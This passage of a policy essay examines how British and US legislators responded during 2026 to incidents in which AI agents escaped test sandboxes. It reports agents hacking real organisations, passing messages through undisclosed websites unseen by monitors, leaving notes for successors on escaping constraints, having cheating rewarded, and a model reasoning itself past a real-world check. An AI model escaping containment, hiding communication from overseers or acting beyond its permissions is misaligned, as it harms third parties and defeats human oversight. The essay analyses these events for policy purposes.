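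Byrne's question had prompted these remarks. In the transcript he published (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), he asked about companies that use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", which he said created a new risk of loss of control. His committee's summary from 12 days earlier did not mention this subject. He called it the urgent debate of the past month, and his committee had already agreed its text during that month.

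Burnham replied by quoting a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. De Zoete and the institute's director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that they found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

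The two officials' most important warning for legislators, near the end of the letter, was that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted any law to rest on evidence of where AI was heading. If the institute is right, a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late to use. That strengthens the case for passing disclosure rules early, which California accepted after the veto.

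Burnham gave four principles for an international agreement. They overlap with the gaps the committee identified, as Byrne told him, but each leaves an important decision open.

| Burnham's principle | Related gaps | Not yet decided |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene | Containment; the power to stop | Whether a government could order a company to halt |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents rapidly | Incident reporting | What counts as an incident, the deadline and the penalty |
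| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Access to models; verification | Whether companies must let the experts in |
| AI serves good purposes and stays away from "bad actors" | Releases that nobody can reverse | Whether developers may still publish their models' weights |

Incident reporting, which the committee asked about in September, also appears on the prime minister's list. The power to stop became vaguer, because "intervene" could mean that a minister may block a release or only that an engineer can switch a system off. The four principles also don't address liability, whistleblowers or the definition of acceptable harm. Burnham went further than he needed to on verification, suggesting that experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". Marius Hobbhahn had asked US senators for exactly this two months earlier.

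### Why the prime minister changed his tone

In the week before the session, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. He told the chairs that victims had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. On 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he said that even some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed.

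The comparison of cyberattacks is hard to interpret because Burnham did not give the numbers behind it. If there had been only ten reports in the previous six months, 11 in November would have been enough to make it true. Organisations may also have become quicker to suspect AI after months of news about rogue agents. Even a real increase would not show that AI is close to escaping control, because an attack that people carry out with AI tools is misuse.

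The attack on the department still looks like a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was sudden and public and hit the government itself. But it coincided with the institute's letter and with Britain's approaching presidency of the G20, which Burnham had already promised to use for AI. He could have responded to the attack by talking only about cybersecurity. He also talked about recursive self-improvement, which suggests that the letter and the conversations with company heads mattered more than the attack for that part of his message.

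The government's response has been more modest. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, as well as a rapid review of cyber defences across departments and an investigation into the attack. The government will also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported in July that parliamentarians had complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it". The amendment only commits ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services, and it would not close any of the committee's ten gaps.

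Burnham's larger aim is to agree a compact on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects that year to be hugely important for regulation. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach the developers that British law cannot. However, a compact may be a statement of intent, whereas the convention Byrne's committee wants would be a treaty. Waiting for either also gives ministers a reason to delay rules on access and reporting that Britain could adopt alone. By custom, the government's formal reply to the committee is due in mid-January 2027.

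### What Anthropic would not share

Byrne ended the exchange by asking whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles, and he gave an example that suggested they might not. In October METR had reported on how far AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic, but the published version had redactions. Byrne told the prime minister that the missing evidence was about using AI "to keep AI safe", which was not quite right, since the report was about AI speeding up the work of building AI.

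He also asked Anthropic for the full report. The company declined on 4 December, saying that the redacted passages contained commercially sensitive information that could help other developers move faster. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), noting that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and had called the findings serious. He said the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

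That criticism is only partly fair. If the redacted passages explain how to automate research, publishing them could intensify the race that Byrne's committee had worried about in September. Keeping them secret would then serve the public interest as well as Anthropic's commercial interest. But this argument applies to publication, and Byrne was now asking for a confidential copy. A handful of MPs reading it would not speed up a rival's work unless one of them leaked it.

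The dispute is a small test of the voluntary system the committee had criticised, because Parliament depended on Anthropic's consent to see the redacted material. That material bears directly on how fast companies are automating AI research, which Burnham had just called a matter of global urgency. The committee could formally order Anthropic's British staff to produce the report, but the full text may be held only in California. Byrne gave the company until 11 December.

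## What Congress did after the warnings of 2026

Other legislators had found before Byrne that an AI company would decide what they could read. Members of Congress had been asking OpenAI and Anthropic for records of their agents' behaviour since August. Over the rest of 2026 they also met scientists in private and introduced bills, while Republican leaders and the White House argued for patience. By early December Congress had passed no law on the dangers of advanced AI.

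### First reactions to the Hugging Face attack

Senator Maria Cantwell brought up the attack at a telecommunications hearing on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI acknowledged it. In the exchange (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A*, 2026), she began with a model that "broke out of the sandbox", the sealed environment where developers run tests. Most of her other examples were of people misusing AI to design pathogens, enrich uranium or attack networks.

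Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist, told Cantwell that critical infrastructure needed better defences and that the government's own biologists and nuclear experts should help test models before release. He also wanted officials to look at what else an attacker needs, such as access to biological agents. He thought the problem was too large for companies to certify their own safety, and Cantwell replied that self-certification had not worked in aviation either. Neither discussed how to contain AI agents during a company's own tests, where the attack had begun.

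Four days later, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, announced that they had asked OpenAI for a briefing. They wanted to know how the models had got round their safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Senators told the administration that a proper process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework" and gave it 30 days to explain its current policy (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

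### The letters of 10 August

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, organised three letters on 10 August. Only Democrats signed them.

| Recipient | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 | Publish the logs and answer 23 questions |
| Anthropic | 22 | Publish the logs and answer 17 questions |
| Speaker Mike Johnson | 19 | Hold hearings with the heads of AI companies under oath |

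Some of the questions to OpenAI were more technical than almost anything members had asked at a hearing. One concerned the company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous models. In the letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), members pointed out that OpenAI had admitted in February that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work alone for long periods. Yet that month it released a model without certain safeguards against misalignment, on the grounds that the model lacked this ability. The watchdog's complaint under California's SB 53 appears to concern the same release.

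Two other questions concerned future automated AI research. Members asked which internal systems would let a model influence the training or safety testing of a later one, and whether any agent had left notes or code for its successors to find. Reuters had reported that one agent wrote down how others could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. If an agent can shape the next model, switching off that agent does not end the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar argument to the Senate seven weeks later.

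The letter to Anthropic concerned three break-ins the company had disclosed on 30 July. Irregular, a firm that ran tests for Anthropic, had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Three Claude models, which had been told they had no internet access, then hacked three real organisations. Anthropic classed these as operational failures, not alignment failures, because the models believed the internet was simulated.

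Members asked how Anthropic knew what its models believed. Anthropic's published evidence was the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. In the letter (also available from Representative Casar's office, 2026), members cited Anthropic's own finding that such reasoning often omits what is driving a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tried anything else, such as activation probes, which search a model's internal signals for signs of a belief, or counterfactual re-runs, which repeat a test with one fact changed. If a model in such a re-run attacks just as readily when it has good evidence that the internet is real, a mistaken belief cannot explain the attack.

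Anthropic's next step should depend on whether the models were confused or misaligned, because better-sealed tests would solve much of the problem in the first case but only hide it in the second. A member of Congress is unlikely to get through this question and a useful reply in a five-minute turn.

In the third letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) told Johnson that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine" for something much worse. They added that AI threatened to displace millions of workers, which gave members who cared more about jobs a reason to sign. But members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. They needed Johnson, who had met Sam Altman in June. Johnson had called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" framework for AI.

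### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week later. Neither company released its logs. Representative Casar called both replies insufficient in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

OpenAI mostly referred Representative Casar to a conference talk, its own published report and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. His office's follow-up letter listed what these sources left out. OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission or how it had classified the models involved. It had neither confirmed nor denied reports of disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. It had also withheld the exact instructions and scoring rules it gave the agents, which outsiders would need to work out why cheating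 was rewarded.

Casar said the outside investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That is longer than the single week mentioned in Senator Blumenthal's letter but still excludes the message boards that agents had used since May.

Anthropic disclosed more about what its models had been thinking. Casar (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how the model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This supports Anthropic's claim that the model held a false belief, but it also supports Casar's suspicion, because training that rewards a model for finishing a task could favour any belief that lets it continue. Anthropic had run experiments to test the belief but told him little about the results.

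Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. That is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but the company did not say which models, dates or kinds of test the runs covered. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and its earliest break-in had gone unnoticed since April. Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's systems would have caught the incidents on their own.

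He also asked whether Anthropic would follow OpenAI in holding back large training runs while it checked its safeguards. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. Neither appears to have published a further reply to him, and he could not enforce the deadline. A letter gives members room to ask a difficult question, but it also lets a company avoid the question without anyone watching.

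### Sanders's private briefing

On 16 September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, held an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who had investigated the attack. No AI company was on the programme, whereas executives had taken part in the Senate's closed forums in 2023.

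Because Cotra attended, senators could hear about evidence as well as forecasts. Shortly before the briefing, six research groups had reported that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten undisclosed websites besides the German one. No monitoring system had detected the posts on the German site.

Sanders spoke to journalists after the meeting and promoted his forthcoming bill. News accounts do not name the senators who attended or report what they said afterwards, so it is impossible to tell whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. Senators have less temptation to grandstand in a private briefing, but voters get no record of what their senators learned or of any position they might later have to defend.

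### Three bills and what they assume

Three federal bills responded to the dangers that witnesses had described. They differ mainly in how much harm their sponsors think the country can tolerate before the government acts.

| Bill | Assumption about the danger | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's liability bill | Agents will do damage that courts can trace to a company and money can repair | After harm |
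| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Government tests can reveal dangerous models in time | Before release |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Some systems will be uncontrollable once they exist | During development |

The main objection to Josh Hawley's bill on liability for hacking by AI agents is that it applies only after the damage is done, and works poorly if the company can't pay for all of it. Hawley's answer is to require testing as well. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that on 29 September, the day before his hearing on rogue agents, he argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory testing before release. At that point he had not yet introduced the liability bill but still planned to.

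Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a year earlier, on 29 September 2025, according to Captain Compliance's *Congress's AI Evaluation Act*. The bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced systems, and developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and details of a model's design on request. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack.

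Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes classified tests, outside assessments and attempts to break a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those of real attackers. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, whereas California's SB 53 allows a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Officials would also draw up options, including nationalisation, for the most extreme cases.

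The bill's supporters include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for directing tests at loss of control and scheming, and for giving the government detailed information before a model reaches the public.

The strongest objection is that a rule triggered by release would not have covered the internal OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack. The bill also seems to require companies to take part in the programme before release but not to pass its tests, so a company could release a model despite alarming results.

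Hawley and Blumenthal can reply that the programme is meant to collect evidence, which the Energy Department would have to use to write a plan for permanent federal oversight. That is a reasonable defence of a first step, and it resembles the argument that persuaded Gavin Newsom to sign SB 53. But Congress has not passed the bill, which would have been more useful when the senators proposed it, ten months before the attack.

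### The ban and its precursor traits

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

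*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the definition includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That would cover artificial general intelligence as well. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, even if it is worse than people at other things.

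The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The ban would close the gap in the testing bill by covering an internal research model like OpenAI's.

The bill would also apply to much else. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill punishes companies for what future systems might do. Sanders and Casar had themselves said in September that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, both of which the bill lists as traits. By that description, the leading companies would already be breaking the law. The criminal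 penalties would cover recklessness as well as intent.

The objection is strong, though it depends partly on what "automate" means. A court might decide that a model automates research only if it can do the whole process, which existing models cannot. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of its research would then not be enough for Claude to qualify, though it might still qualify under "greatly accelerate". But a company facing 20-year sentences would not want to test the narrower reading, and the sponsors' own words support the broader one.

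Stopping current work is part of the sponsors' purpose. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay work if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The sponsors say the bill holds the companies to those promises. This is an effective reply to an executive who made such a promise, but it does not explain why the ban should apply to systems with "any" of six traits, when some of those traits, such as skill at finding security flaws, also help defenders.

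Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, opposed the ban on the day Sanders announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, possibly of several years, but thinks a permanent and unilateral ban goes too far. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, so its sponsors do not intend the ban to stay unilateral. But the domestic ban would not wait for an agreement, so the sponsors still face the objection about China that senators raised at Hawley's hearing.

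Some people inside the companies disagreed with Marcus. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, said existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The same report said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

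Sanders was also addressing candidates in the midterm elections, which were six weeks away. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu for *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026). A bill that cannot pass may still make its opponents explain what they would do instead.

### The case for waiting

Johnson gave his answer on 29 September, after he and President Trump had lunch at the White House with Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and other executives. House Democrats had asked seven weeks earlier for several of them to testify under oath. Johnson said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and "continue to assess and further deliberate", according to Roll Call. He did not commit to writing a bill and instead praised the industry's statement of principles, which he said provided for strong internal controls and for outside review.

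That statement became the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the executives signed. It makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and lists steps the company should take. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

The document is less hostile to regulation than its reception suggested, since its signatories accept that Congress or regulators may eventually need to make the steps compulsory. So the White House and its critics disagree mainly about when. A voluntary agreement can show which precautions are practical before Congress requires them, and companies can revise it faster than Congress can amend a law. But neither Johnson nor the document named an event or test result that would show it was time for compulsory rules, so the wait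 has no defined end.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the sharpest criticism of the experts. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he said in an interview on 3 October (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He thought the people at the laboratories had to take responsibility for the risks. When asked about executives who wanted regulation, he said, "Well, then they should slow down."

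He had a point about executives. In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for the industry to slow its most advanced work, and it is fair to ask why they did not start with their own companies. But his criticism does not fit the Senate's witnesses well. Three days before the interview appeared, they had proposed embedded evaluators, incident reporting and a limit on research computing. OpenAI had also asked Congress in September for mandatory national safety rules, although it based them on requirements it said it already met.

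Bessent's advice to slow down is also hard to reconcile with his warning that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". A company that slows down alone loses ground to both American and Chinese rivals. If the whole industry slows down, the United States gives up some of the lead he wants to protect, unless China slows down too. Trump had said the week before that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

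The administration did plan something narrower, a system for warning Beijing about serious AI incidents. Bessent had discussed rogue agents with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September. Such a system could help both governments react in time, but Washington can only pass on what it knows, and no federal law requires companies to report an escaped agent to the government. To make the system reliable, Congress would probably have to pass the kind of reporting rule Johnson declined to promise.

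### Warner's request and Cruz's objection

The Senate came closest to a decision on the day of the White House lunch, when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked it to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release and follow enforceable security standards. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents threatened national security, both longer than California's deadlines.

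Warner asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for independent judges and a federal standard that also dealt with the "patchwork of state laws".

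Cruz was right about the procedure, since Warner's bill did not yet have a number and the Senate would have created a powerful regulator without amendments or a vote. But "hastily" is harder to defend as a description of Congress's work on AI. Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency more than three years earlier, and Cruz, as chairman, could have scheduled a committee vote on his own bill. He said he was working on one about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

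Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party "that doesn't think we need to move". Brian Schatz and Andy Kim spoke for the bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, preferred to begin with rules that companies set for themselves and perhaps a form of certification. Because one objection was enough to block the bill, the other senators did not have to show whether Warner was right, and most could express concern without supporting or opposing a specific measure.

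Signatures are a slightly better guide, because a member who signs a letter publicly backs a specific request. Only 29 House members, about one in 15, signed the letter to OpenAI, even though demanding answers from a company is easier for a member than voting to regulate it. Only 17 of the 29 also signed the letter asking Johnson for hearings. Doris Matsui, who had led the OpenAI letter with Casar, did not. The gap may mean little, since the OpenAI letter also called for hearings.

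A survey cited in the Associated Press report on the proposed ban showed growing concern about AI's effect on the environment, which could lead a voter to oppose data centres without fearing superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon have allied against data centres. That alliance could produce votes for limits on construction, but it might not hold for a ban on certain kinds of research.

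Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the November election, and otherwise take up the subject in the session after the election. In effect, he was waiting for a focusing event and treating the Hugging Face attack as too small to be one.

### Proposals for the next Congress

By November, several people who wanted legislation had narrowed their aim to automated AI research. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls for a joint select committee on the subject in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, arguing that the threat is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Such a committee is temporary and has members from both chambers.

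Such a committee would address the division of AI oversight among several committees. In the Senate alone, Judiciary, Commerce, Banking and a homeland security subcommittee had all held hearings on AI, and each saw only the part of the problem that fell within its own powers. A single committee could hire specialist staff and hear all the evidence.

The precedent is discouraging, however. In 2011 Congress set up a joint select committee to reduce the federal deficit and guaranteed its proposals a vote, but the 12 members, half from each party, could not agree on any. A committee on AI would also need the support of the leaders who had decided to wait. They might favor one for the wrong reason, as a respectable way to postpone a decision.

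Casar reached a similar priority in a different way. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He then proposed a "skinny bill" against it, which he thought might win some Republican support.

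A bill on one trait would be easier to defend than a ban on six, and it would address the process that Kokotajlo had described to the Senate. But when an interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill, which, as Reason notes, never defines recursive self-improvement. A narrower bill would need that definition even more. A definition that covered every use of AI to write code for an AI company would ban ordinary office software, while one that covered only systems that design their successors with no human involved would let a company avoid the ban by keeping one engineer involved.

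In a speech to the Senate in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, *Newsweek* reported. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
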